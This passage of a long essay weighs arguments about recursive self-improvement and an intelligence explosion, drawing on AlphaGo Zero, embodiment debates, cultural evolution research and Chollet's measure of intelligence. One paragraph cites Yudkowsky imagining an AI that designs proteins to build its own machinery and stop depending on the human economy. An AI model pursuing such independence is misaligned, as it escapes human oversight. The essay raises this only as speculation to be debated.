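Human Go players learn from recorded games and from stronger opponents, so their skill depends heavily on their surroundings. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, also started from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without human games by playing against itself, and within three days it was far stronger than any person. Yudkowsky doubts that even John von Neumann could have reinvented the game alone and then beaten its masters.

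Programs of this kind have two main parts, LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). One part proposes promising moves so the program does not have to explore every possibility, and the other estimates how good each position is. When a game ends, the program uses the result to correct the estimates it made during play, a method called reinforcement learning.

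AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence against the idea that an environment always changes slowly. The program still needed an environment, but DeepMind could supply one in software because the rules of Go are short enough to program exactly, simulating a game takes little compute, and the rules determine the winner. AlphaZero, a later program that also learned chess, played 40 million games against itself, according to a comment in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would finish about 220,000, so playing 40 million would take more than 180 such lifetimes.

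Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between Go and the more general problems that people solve. He writes that human civilisation also taught itself by a kind of self-play, since no outsider taught it science. But civilisation ran its trials in the real world, where they took as long as harvests and chemical reactions take. Whether a machine can repeat AlphaGo Zero's achievement in other domains depends on the time and resources each trial takes and on how anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

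| Problem | Can a computer run a true trial? | Cost of one trial | What settles the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game of Go | Yes | Very little computing | The rules |
| A formal mathematical proof | Yes | Usually little | A proof-checking program |
| A program with stated tests | Mostly | Seconds to hours | The tests |
| A small AI experiment | Yes | Hours or days on some chips | A benchmark, then a researcher |
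| A full-scale AI training run | Yes | Weeks or months on very many chips | Benchmarks, researchers and users |
| A robot clearing a table | Only roughly | Little in simulation, more in a kitchen | A camera or a person |
| A new drug | No | Years | Patients' health |

AI research is more like Go than most sciences are, because its experiments consist of running programs. A computer can carry out these experiments directly, whereas a chemist who simulates a reaction still has to check the result in a flask.

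The resemblance is weaker when experiments are expensive or their results need human judgment. Nobody can run 40 million full-scale training runs. LeCun also notes that a system can rate its own programs and proofs by running or checking them, but that most outputs need a person to judge them. Much of AI research falls between these cases. A test score shows whether a small model improved, but not whether the improvement will carry over to a larger model or whether the idea was worth testing.

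Being able to check answers exactly doesn't guarantee finding a correct one. In the 1950s, as LeCun recounts, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built a program called the General Problem Solver on the idea that a computer can solve any problem if it can search through candidate answers and recognise a correct one. But the number of candidates usually grows too fast for a computer to try them all. A salesman who must visit 20 cities and return home can choose among about 61 quadrillion routes. AlphaGo Zero succeeded because it learned which few moves were worth considering, and a machine researcher would need a similar ability to pick out promising experiments.

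### Why some researchers think minds need bodies

Brooks came to the embodiment claim by building robots. A typical robot of the early 1980s used its sensors to build an internal map, planned on the map and then moved, which was slow and failed when the map was wrong. Brooks instead layered simple controllers, each linking sensors to motors. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, and a layer above it made the robot wander. His robots needed no detailed map because they could keep checking the world directly. He concluded that engineers should build intelligence as evolution had, starting with the ability to act in the world.

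Moravec's paradox is the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 claim that computers can fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers but struggle to match a one-year-old's perception and mobility (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). He attributed this to a billion years of evolution, which made people so good at sensing and moving that they don't notice the difficulty.

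Mitchell applies the paradox to claims about progress. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the "most challenging of domains", and she asks for whom. The psychologist Gary Marcus had suggested charades as a game that is easier than Go for people but harder for machines.

In 2021 Mitchell counted conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, along with making sense of a scene and walking down a crowded pavement. That list has shortened since ChatGPT appeared the following year. In October 2026 LeCun said that understanding language "turns out to be easy" but that understanding the real world does not, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that failing an apparently obvious task does not by itself show that a machine lacks general intelligence, just as a high IQ test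 score does not show that it has broad ability.

Moravec also claimed, more boldly, that reasoning works only because older, unconscious knowledge of sensing and moving supports it. Language models seem to count against this, since they write programs and solve mathematical problems without having bodies. A defender can reply that they got this knowledge indirectly, from text written by people with bodies. That may well be true, but then a machine can get the knowledge it needs from text, and lacking a body doesn't prevent it from reasoning.

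The fourth fallacy Mitchell describes is the belief that "intelligence is all in the brain". She traces it to mid-twentieth-century psychology, which treated the mind as a computer and the body as its input and output devices. Newell and Simon built the same idea into AI when they proposed that a system for manipulating symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence. Mitchell also finds it in estimates of how much computing power would match a human brain. According to one report, 10¹⁵ calculations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. Mitchell points out that this estimate assumes no body is needed.

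Mitchell cites neuroscientists who have found rich connections between the brain structures that control thought and those that control sensing and movement. She also cites psychologists and linguists who have found that people understand many abstract ideas through physical ones, as when they speak of grasping an argument. She adds that emotions and social life seem to be part of human intelligence. She thinks nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" that engineers could separate from them, so she distrusts thought experiments about superintelligent machines that lack common sense.

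All of this evidence concerns human minds. It doesn't show that every mind must work the same way, and Mitchell doesn't claim that it does. She lists how far thought can be separated from the body as an open question. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop at which she spoke, records a milder version of her claim, that nothing beyond the brain produces intelligence, but that intelligence is hard to understand without viewing the brain as part of a body in a particular environment. Engineers, however, often build things before they understand them, and Mitchell quotes Eric Horvitz of Microsoft calling the AI work of his time "a kind of alchemy".

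### LeCun's four-year-old

LeCun put numbers on the embodiment claim in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said that a large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the child's optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, calculates the last figure from two eyes, a million nerve fibres per eye, and ten bytes a second per fibre.

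LeCun's arithmetic is correct. At 20 megabytes a second, the child receives 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes over 16,000 hours (57.6 million seconds), which LeCun rounds to 10¹⁵. That is over fifty times the size of the model's training text.

LeCun has since changed both inputs. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him estimating the text at 10¹⁴ bytes and the optic nerve's data rate at about one megabyte a second. In Paris in July 2026, he again gave 10¹⁴ bytes for the text and said that a four-year-old had taken in about the same amount through vision, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

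| | 2024 figures | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Optic nerves, per second | 20 megabytes | 1 megabyte |
| Time awake by age four | 57.6 million seconds | 57.6 million seconds |
| Visual data by age four | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Visual data divided by text | 58 | 0.58 |

The ratio of the child's data to the model's has fallen a hundredfold. On the later figures, the child has seen a little over half as much data as the model has read. "About the same" is a fair description of that, unlike The Next Web's headline. LeCun kept his conclusion after his numbers changed, so it probably never depended much on them.

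Counting bytes is a poor way to measure what a learner gains because, as Fridman objected, video is highly repetitive while text conveys a lot in few bytes. LeCun replies that language is only an approximate record of what people perceive and imagine, and that repetition is useful because a system can learn from it by predicting what comes next.

The comparison looks very different when measured in words. *AI Learning Efficiency* estimates that a child hears at most 105 million words in four years, using a deliberately high assumption of 100 words a minute for twelve hours every day. LeCun's 10¹³ tokens are about 7.5 trillion words, some 70,000 times more. Something other than the number of words they hear evidently helps children learn to talk, and LeCun proposes vision. But the comment in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that the comparison should also include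 blind and deafblind people, as well as the images that current models train on. People born blind learn to speak and reason without any of LeCun's visual data, so the help must come from something else, such as touch, hearing, their own actions or what they inherit.

### World models and robots in 2026

LeCun's remedy is a world model, a system that predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A machine with such a model could simulate different actions and choose a sequence that reaches a goal. In his view, language models do this badly or not at all.

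Training a world model on video is difficult because much of a video is unpredictable. A dropped bottle will fall and perhaps splash, but nobody can predict every droplet. A system trained to predict each pixel produces a blurry average. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns the scene into a simplified description that leaves out the unpredictable details, then makes predictions about that description.

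Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue world models at his own company, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Computer scientist Louis Castricato is also looking beyond text. He was in his eighth year of studying language models when he began to feel that he was reaching a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

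LeCun says that AMI's video models can already notice physically impossible events. Tech Times reported, however, that May 2026 preprints from his own circle showed current JEPA models to be brittle. In a November 2026 preprint described in Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026), Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku proved that a world model trained only on what actually happened lacks the information to answer certain questions about what would have happened otherwise. For example, if an unknown current pushes a boat off course, the model cannot work out where the boat would have gone in the same current if its pilot had steered differently, however large the model is and however much data it has seen.

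Their solution uses the observed outcome, which contains traces of the current, to correct the model's predictions for other courses. In four physics simulators, this raised a standard measure of how well predictions fit the facts from 38–46% to 86–96%. The proof supports LeCun's view that more recorded data will not fix everything. But the solution needed no further data or training and worked in simulators under certain physical conditions, so it doesn't suggest that the model needs a body.

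Robots still fall well short of people. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that there are no Level 5 self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person could. Driverless taxis that keep to mapped parts of certain cities don't qualify. LeCun has a commercial interest in these comparisons because he sells an alternative to language models, but he was already making them in 2024, before he founded AMI. Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks easy for people are hard for machines, has stopped applying to conversation since 2021 but still applies to housework.

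### Whether AI research needs a body

In the Seoul talk, LeCun also said that language models excel at predictable sequences such as coding and mathematics, The Korea Times reports. Those skills make up much of the daily work of AI research, so LeCun, who presses the embodiment claim hardest, accepts that machines have many of the skills a self-improvement loop would use. He also believes that intelligence must be grounded in some reality but that the reality could be simulated, which makes a physical body optional.

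LeCun still doesn't expect runaway self-improvement soon. He thinks human-level AI needs several conceptual breakthroughs, and that for a long time AI systems will work like research assistants directed by people, even if they become better than people at research. These are reasons to doubt that machines will have the right ideas or set their own goals, and they would apply equally to a machine with a body.

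A specialised AI could drive recursive self-improvement by designing training methods better than any person can, even if it couldn't load a dishwasher. It might later turn to robotics as well. Yudkowsky imagines a "MotorCortex Zero" that practises for three days on randomly generated simulated bodies and can then quickly learn to control any body of that kind. Nobody has shown that this would work in the physical world, where floors can be slippery and objects can break.

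Sceptics have a better reply, that AI research depends on the physical world even if the researcher has no body. Recursive self-improvement needs chips and electricity, so somebody has to build factories and power stations. It also needs data. A system that learns from real kitchens or cells can collect data only as fast as they produce it, and a robot arm cannot stack plates a thousand times faster to speed up training. Developers also learn about a model's faults by deploying it. LeCun describes systems that look brilliant until somebody asks a question unlike any in their training, and developers can never foresee all such questions.

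Each of these limits has a partial answer. Researchers can find better methods for the chips they already have. A system learning to program or prove theorems can generate its own practice problems and check its own answers, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. An AI company can deploy a new model to its own researchers, the users whose complaints matter most to recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky goes much further and imagines an agent that can design proteins to order, which could then build its own machinery and stop depending on the human economy, though it would need a laboratory to make the first protein.

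The limits set by chips, data and users come from the environmental claim, and a human research team would face them too. In Chollet's factory-line analogy, each is a station, and progress depends on how fast each can run when research speeds up.

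## Culture and shared knowledge as the source of intelligence

People think in an environment made up largely of other people and what earlier generations left behind. Chollet argues that most human problem-solving ability lies in this environment, in language, tools, books, mathematics and institutions, rather than in individual brains. In a passage that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he writes that a scientist who makes a breakthrough passes much of the work to computers, colleagues, paper notes and mathematical notation. The scientist also completes a process that already spans decades and thousands of people, and may matter to that process about as much as one transistor matters to a chip.

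On this account, the self-improving system is civilisation, which has been improving for thousands of years at a pace Chollet considers roughly linear. He expects artificial brains to contribute to this process without fundamentally changing it. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in his 2021 *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*.

### Children who grew up without culture

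Chollet's most striking evidence is feral children. He writes that children raised in the wild from their earliest years effectively become animals, and can no longer acquire language or human behaviour when they return to civilisation. He uses them, along with the example of a gifted person 10,000 years ago who never learned to read, to argue that a human brain achieves little without culture.

The historical record of feral children is poor. Amala and Kamala, two of the best-known, were girls in Bengal supposedly raised by wolves. The only source for their story is the clergyman who claimed to have discovered them and who ran the orphanage where they lived. Serge Aroles, a French surgeon, spent four years searching archives for evidence of every feral child reported between 1304 and 1954. He concluded that the Bengal story was a hoax and that only one case was authentic.

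The one case Aroles considers authentic does not match Chollet's description. Marie-Angélique Memmie Le Blanc, a Native American girl, lived wild in the forests of France from age nine until villagers captured her at 19, and she learned to read and write as an adult. But her case does not refute Chollet, because she had lived among people for her first nine years.

Cases of confinement are better documented. The Californian girl known as Genie was about 20 months old when her father began to keep her in a locked room, and she had no first language when the authorities found her at 13. She gradually learned some English. But her father had also starved her, tied her down and deprived her of almost all stimulation, so nobody can tell how much of the damage came from the lack of culture. The evidence from children found in the woods is also doubtful, because parents may have abandoned some of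 them for disabilities they already had.

These cases fit the view that children need human contact to develop normally, which few people dispute. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky disputes the conclusion drawn from it. He points out that eyesight also fails to develop properly in a child who sees nothing, yet the brain's visual area doesn't get its whole design from outside. Light was reliably present during evolution, so genes evolved that depend on it. Other people were reliably present too, so genes could come to depend on them in the same way. The failure of an isolated child therefore shows that the brain needs a certain input, but not how much of the child's eventual ability that input contains, or that an engineer would have to build a mind with the same need.

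### The collective brain

Research on cultural evolution provides better evidence for Chollet's general point than cases of feral children do. Researchers call human culture cumulative, meaning that people keep, combine and add to useful changes over generations until they have technologies that nobody could have created alone.

Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics and Joseph Henrich of Harvard compare a society to a brain in which people are the neurons (*Innovation in the collective brain*, 2016). They argue that an invention doesn't need a heroic genius, just as a thought doesn't need one particular neuron. They point to explorers with normal, large human brains who failed to survive in unfamiliar places because they lacked local know-how.

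Muthukrishna and Henrich trace new ideas to luck, gradual improvement and recombination, in which someone connects previously separate ideas. At least 22 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan made theirs a commercial success. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection after both had read Thomas Malthus and travelled among islands. In LSE's *our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna concludes that innovators do better to be "social rather than smart".

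Both sides of this argument cite Einstein's years at the patent office. Flo Crivello, a blogger who says that AI is outside his competence, asks why a clerk discovered special relativity when many professors had more time, books and colleagues. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that Einstein was well placed to do so. He evaluated patents for electrical devices, including some for synchronising time, which later appeared in his thought experiments, and he cultivated friendships with leading scientists. This is compatible with Einstein also having exceptional ability, since many people saw the same patents without discovering relativity. However, simultaneous discoveries count against Crivello's claim that civilisation moves as fast as its fastest member, because they suggest that someone else would often have made the same discovery soon afterwards.

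Henrich had put part of this theory into a mathematical model in 2004. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, and most fall short. The reply to critics by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, gives a version in which learners copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their own parents otherwise. The average skill then changes in each generation by

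*p* × [−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)]

where α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β measures how widely the copies vary, and *N* is the number of people who learn from one another. Variation matters because a few learners happen to surpass the person they copied, and a larger population produces more of them. Skill holds steady when the terms in brackets cancel. If α is five times β, that takes about 83 people, and if α is seven times β it takes about 616. Below that number, the society gradually loses the skill.

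### Whether population size drives technology

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. He argued that the islanders' technology became simpler because too few people were left to learn from.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, in which case population size has no effect on cultural complexity. Henrich and his colleagues reply that this holds only if people never learn from someone more skilled. If they do so even occasionally, population size still has an effect, though it takes longer to appear. They add that the critics' own sources show children learning first from their parents and later from more successful adults.

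Field data have not settled whether larger populations develop more complex tools, as the model predicts. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, found that islands with small populations had simpler fishing tools when Europeans first arrived. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* disputes that the Oceanic and Tasmanian data support the model. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the predicted pattern among 40 groups of farmers and herders. Among hunter-gatherers, however, surveys described in *Expanding the causal menu* found that the risk of food shortage predicts tool complexity better than population density does. More than two-thirds of all tests have failed to support the population hypothesis. Henrich and his colleagues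 answer that many of those tests counted everyone in a census, when the model concerns only people who share information.

Laboratory experiments also disagree, partly because they let people learn in different ways. In *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, Muthukrishna and colleagues had successive groups of volunteers learn difficult tasks such as tying complex knots. Volunteers who could learn from five predecessors did markedly better than those who could learn from only one. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite result from a similar experiment in which 543 students folded paper planes.

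In Fay's experiment, each student saw the planes of one, two or four predecessors and then built one. Over eight generations, the average flight distance rose by 1.21 metres in the one-predecessor chains. The larger groups showed no reliable improvement, and in the groups of four the average distance fell by 0.23 metres. From the start, students in the larger groups had better planes to copy, but they copied less accurately. The researchers suspect that four planes overloaded the students' short-term memory. These students had to look at every plane, good or bad, whereas those in the knot-tying study knew each predecessor's score and could concentrate on the best.

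Nobody in this dispute denies that culture accumulates. It is much less certain that adding people speeds up the accumulation, because any speedup depends on whether they can find the best ideas among many and copy them accurately. The same condition would apply to a population of machines.

### From one human to one AI

Chollet uses the dependence on civilisation to argue that an AI could not build a better AI. The argument has two premises.

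1. No single human being, working alone, can design an intelligence greater than his or her own.
2. An AI is in the same position as a single human being.
3. So no AI can design an intelligence greater than its own.

In support of premise 1, he notes that billions of people have lived and none has done it. Crivello answers that nobody had run 100 metres in under ten seconds until somebody did. The record is also weaker evidence than it seems, since almost none of those billions tried, and nobody before the twentieth century had an electronic computer. Still, premise 1 is plausible, because anyone who builds an AI today relies on chips, programming languages and mathematics that other people made.

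Yudkowsky attacks the general principle he thinks Chollet's argument needs, that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has by working hard on it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, refutes this principle, as does AlphaGo Zero's success at Go. Chollet could reply that designing AI differs from playing chess, but he would have to explain how. His best available answer is that the rules of chess determine the result of every game, while much of AI research has no such automatic test of success.

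Premise 2 is much weaker than premise 1, because an AI's situation differs from a lone person's in at least three ways.

An AI starts with culture through its training text. By Chollet's own theory, a system that has absorbed so much of civilisation's knowledge should be far more capable than a brain that starts without it, so the feral child is the wrong comparison. Text leaves some knowledge out, however. Muthukrishna and Henrich stress that people copy many useful practices without understanding them, and some of that know-how exists only in what people do. This gap matters less for AI research than for most trades, because so much of the field's work consists of code, papers and recorded experiments.

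Developers can copy a trained model exactly, and the copies need no training of their own. People each have to learn from the beginning, which takes more and more time. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues note in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022) that university students who stop short of a doctorate typically learn no mathematics developed after 1900. Scientists now train for longer and make their major contributions later in life.

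Third, copies of an AI can work together. Crivello points out that nobody would stop at one seed AI, and that an owner with enough hardware could run a million of them, which nobody can do with a gifted human. Boaz Barak had the same idea when he described a simulated population of ordinary people, which he expected to accelerate discovery.

Given these differences, the argument shows only that a single copy of an AI without tools, colleagues or a library may well be unable to design its successor. Companies have no reason to run AI that way. The AI systems that matter for recursive self-improvement would have access to civilisation's stored knowledge and would add to it, much as a research institute does.

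### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess game to argue that large groups of people work together badly. Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that one brain can defeat a thousand brains without having a thousand times their processing power, probably because speech is too slow and narrow to join them into one mind. He expects an AI with fast, direct access to its own tools to waste much less processing power.

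Kasparov's game against the World does show that brainpower doesn't simply add up, but it is a poor model of research. The World's players had to agree on one move at a time, so they could not split into a thousand groups to test different ideas. Scientists can, and they can keep what works for the next generation. Kasparov also had generations of recorded games and analysis to learn from. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning about von Neumann and Go, a champion without them would have lost.

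Crivello's example has the same weakness. He writes that 1.2 million players in the online experiment Twitch Plays Pokémon needed 394 hours to finish a video game that one child can complete in about 25. But they were all steering the same character. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What makes us smart* that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds", and the players had none.

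The examples also challenge the expectation that a population of AI systems would make explosive progress. If groups coordinate badly, a million copies of a model that send one another messages in ordinary language might too. Crivello estimates that AlphaGo used about a megawatt, as much power as 50,000 human brains, and doubts that 50,000 people could have beaten it. But AlphaGo's chips all worked on one search under one program, and success from adding hardware to a single program is weak evidence about what adding copies of a researcher would achieve.

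### Whether copies of an AI make a culture

Even if AI systems will work as populations, a defender of the situated view can doubt that they will be very productive. Muthukrishna and Henrich think new ideas come mostly from people who know different things. Copies of one model have learned the same things in the same way, so they may have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes.

Henrich's formula, although he devised it for people copying skills, shows where machines would gain and where they would lose.

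| Quantity in the formula | People | Copies of one AI model |
|---|---|---|
| α, loss in copying | Large; each person has to learn afresh | Close to zero |
| *N*, number of learners | Limited by births and schooling | Limited by chips and power |
| β, variation among learners | Wide | Narrow, unless developers add variety |
| *p*, how often learners copy the best | Depends on seeing who succeeds | Depends on a reliable test of success |

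Exact copying is a great advantage because a society of machines need never lose a skill. But the gain in each generation grows only with the logarithm of *N*. Going from one learner to 1,000 adds 6.9β, and going from 1,000 to a million adds only another 6.9β. Because β multiplies this term and is zero in a population with no variation, such a population gains nothing from its size. The formula leaves out individual trial and error, which can be very effective. In Fay's experiment, students who folded eight planes on their own improved by 1.38 metres, about as much as the best chains, though they had more practice. Many copies could each practise on different problems and pool the results, but they would then no longer be identical.

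Shared mistakes do the most damage when the copies judge one another's work. If the errors in any two judges' ratings of an idea have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 1,000 ratings is no more accurate than averaging the ratings of two fully independent judges. At a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 judges are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Adding more judges hardly helps, because averaging removes only the errors that the judges don't share.

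Developers can reduce this problem by giving copies different instructions, training them on different data or mixing models from several companies. Variety also has a drawback, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues show with a simple model of a society that has to master *M* fields of knowledge. If everyone has the same mental capacity *b*, specialists can reach skill *b* in one field but have nothing in common with other specialists. Generalists understand one another but reach only *b*/*M* in each field. An AI model with a much larger capacity avoids part of this trade-off, since one system can know both chemistry and programming well. It should also be good at combining ideas from separate fields, if all that takes is having them in one system.

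Outside feedback is harder to supply. Cultural evolution works because people copy what succeeds, and something outside the group determines what succeeds, such as whether a plane flies farther or a harvest feeds a village. Copies of an AI model can get this kind of feedback from a proof checker or a program's tests, even if they are all alike. On a question such as which research direction deserves a year's work, evidence arrives slowly, and until it does the group has only its members' opinions. A direct test of the situated reply would give the same open research problem to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies, with equal computing power for each copy, and have outsiders count the distinct results that held up. If the count rose nearly in proportion to the number of copies, their sameness would matter little. If it levelled off early, a company could not get the equivalent of a civilisation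 simply by running more copies of the same model.

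## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

An argument about whether intelligence can explode needs some way of measuring intelligence, and Chollet's 2017 essay did not provide one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this definition, a system that masters an unfamiliar task after a little practice is more intelligent than one that needs much more practice to reach the same standard.

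### Why skill is not intelligence

AI researchers have usually measured progress by a machine's skill at a particular task, such as chess. Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing the game, and a strong player must have learned it with a general ability that could have been applied to many other things. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, because their developers can produce skill by supplying prior knowledge or data.

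Suppose an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program. The program now solves the puzzle, but the intelligence was the engineer's. Chollet thinks the program has no more intelligence than the ink and paper of a written proof.

To show what data can achieve, he imagines a table that stores video game situations, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, the table could play almost any video game well, yet it would be no better at learning a different one. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that played Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways to win within days. The program had learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

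### The formula

Chollet separates the intelligent system, which learns, from the "skill programs" it produces, which only perform. A training method that can produce game-playing programs is an intelligent system in this sense, and each finished player is a skill program. For a chosen set of tasks, called the scope, he defines the system's intelligence as

*I* = average over all tasks *T* in the scope of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

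| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *θ* | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| *ω* | The value the evaluator places on solving it |
| *C* | A curriculum, meaning one possible course of training on the task |
| *p*(*C*) | The probability that the system goes through that curriculum |
| *GD* | Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1 |
| *P* | Priors, from 0 to 1 |
| *E* | Experience, from 0 upwards |

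The sum Σ covers only the curricula that bring the system up to skill *θ*, so a system that often fails to learn gets a lower score.

Chollet defines the last three quantities by the length of programs. Let *S* be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and *H*(*S*) its length in bits. Let *H*(*S* | *X*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when it has *X* to work from. Then

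*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | untrained system)] / *H*(*S*)

*E* = Σ over training steps of [*H*(*S* | system so far) − *H*(*S* | system so far, new data)] / *H*(*S*)

*GD* = *H*(*S* | untrained system, *B*) / *H*(*S*)

where *B* is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training situations.

If *S* is 1,000 bits long and the untrained system still has to discover 800 of them, *P* is 0.2. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly affects *P*. *E* adds up, step by step, how much the system could have learned from the new data about the part of the solution it still lacks. *E* stops growing once the system has learned the whole solution, which happens sooner for a fast learner than for one that needs repetition.

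Generalisation difficulty is the share of a task's solution that comes from neither the untrained system nor the shortest rule that fits the training examples. In Chollet's illustration, the training examples are two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit them is "true above zero", but it fails on a new point at −0.1 whose correct label is "true". A program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets the new point right, although it takes longer to write down. When the shortest rule that fits the training examples also works on new ones, the difficulty is zero, and a system gets no credit for learning the task.

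Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a given piece of data. Chollet offers it as a guide for research and accepts that other definitions may be valid. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

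### Ten examples and ten million

Suppose two systems learn the same task and both answer 90% of test questions correctly, but one needed ten examples and the other ten million. A benchmark would rank them equal.

To apply the formula, suppose *S* is 1,000 bits long, both systems begin with 200 of those bits, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Each example can teach up to 80 bits that the learner still lacks. The fast learner absorbs all 80 from each example, while the slow one absorbs less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

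| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | 10 | 10,000,000 |
| Final score | 90% | 90% |
| Priors, *P* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience, *E* | 0.8 | about 760,000 |
| *GD* / (*P* + *E*) | 0.5 | about 0.0000007 |

The slow learner's true score may be even lower, because ten million examples may include nearly every situation the test can produce, which would bring the generalisation difficulty close to zero.

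Chollet's formula for intelligence does not include time. If a computer can generate and mark 20,000 examples a second, a learner that needs 10 million examples finishes in 500 seconds, which may be sooner than a person who needs only ten. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency, but leaves them out because he thinks information efficiency is the most useful for guiding research. The omitted kinds may matter more for an intelligence explosion, which depends on how much machines can do and how soon.

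### Adding skills and learning better

Chollet's distinction suggests an objection to recursive self-improvement. A company could train each new model on more code, proofs and worked research problems. Each model would do more of the company's work than the one before, but would still need at least as many examples to learn a new skill. The company would be accumulating skills, and someone would still have to gather new data for every new field.

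This is a useful warning about what rising benchmark scores mean, but it is not much of a barrier to recursive self-improvement. Designing learning systems is a skill that a machine could acquire inefficiently, by trying a huge number of designs, and the designs it found could still be efficient learners. Chollet himself notes that researchers can treat building an intelligent system as an optimisation problem, with a computable approximation of his formula as the target. The practical obstacle is the computation each trial requires, because testing a design means training it.

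The measure is also relative to a scope of tasks. Chollet thinks two systems can be meaningfully compared only if they can learn the same tasks, start from similar priors and aim at the same level of skill. He rejects a single absolute scale, so for him there is no total quantity of intelligence that a machine could raise without limit. But an evaluator could choose the work of an AI laboratory as the scope and test whether each model learns it more efficiently than the last. If this continued for many generations, the lack of an absolute scale would give little reason to dismiss concerns about recursive self-improvement.

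The definition does not fit well with the situated view. In a clip about Einstein from AI Podcast Clips, Chollet calls intelligence "the meeting of great problem solving capabilities with a great problem", and says that a person without the problem has only "potential intelligence". His formula measures something close to that potential. It averages over tasks a system could learn, whether or not it ever encounters them, and accounts for the environment only through the training the system is likely to get. A patent clerk with Einstein's brain and schooling therefore scores as high as Einstein. On this definition, improving a mind alone can raise its intelligence, while the environment limits what the mind achieves.

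### Whether the definition implies a ceiling

In 2019 Chollet saw no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. He wrote that people might build systems that generalise better than humans do or cover a broader scope. But he thought groups and tools made people more general only incrementally.

The formula does have an upper limit. If a learner ends up with the whole of *S*, all of it must have come from priors or experience, so *P* + *E* cannot be much below 1. Generalisation difficulty cannot exceed 1, so neither can the fraction. The fast learner in the example had already reached the maximum for its task. No learner, however clever, can recover 800 missing bits from data that contain only 500. Chollet's later post also describes intelligence as a ratio with an upper bound.

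Nobody knows how close people are to the ceiling, because nobody can compute the ratio for a person. The ceiling also applies to each task separately, so a learner that had reached it on everything people can learn could still learn tasks that people cannot. Chollet allowed for this broader scope.

### The first two ARC-AGI tests

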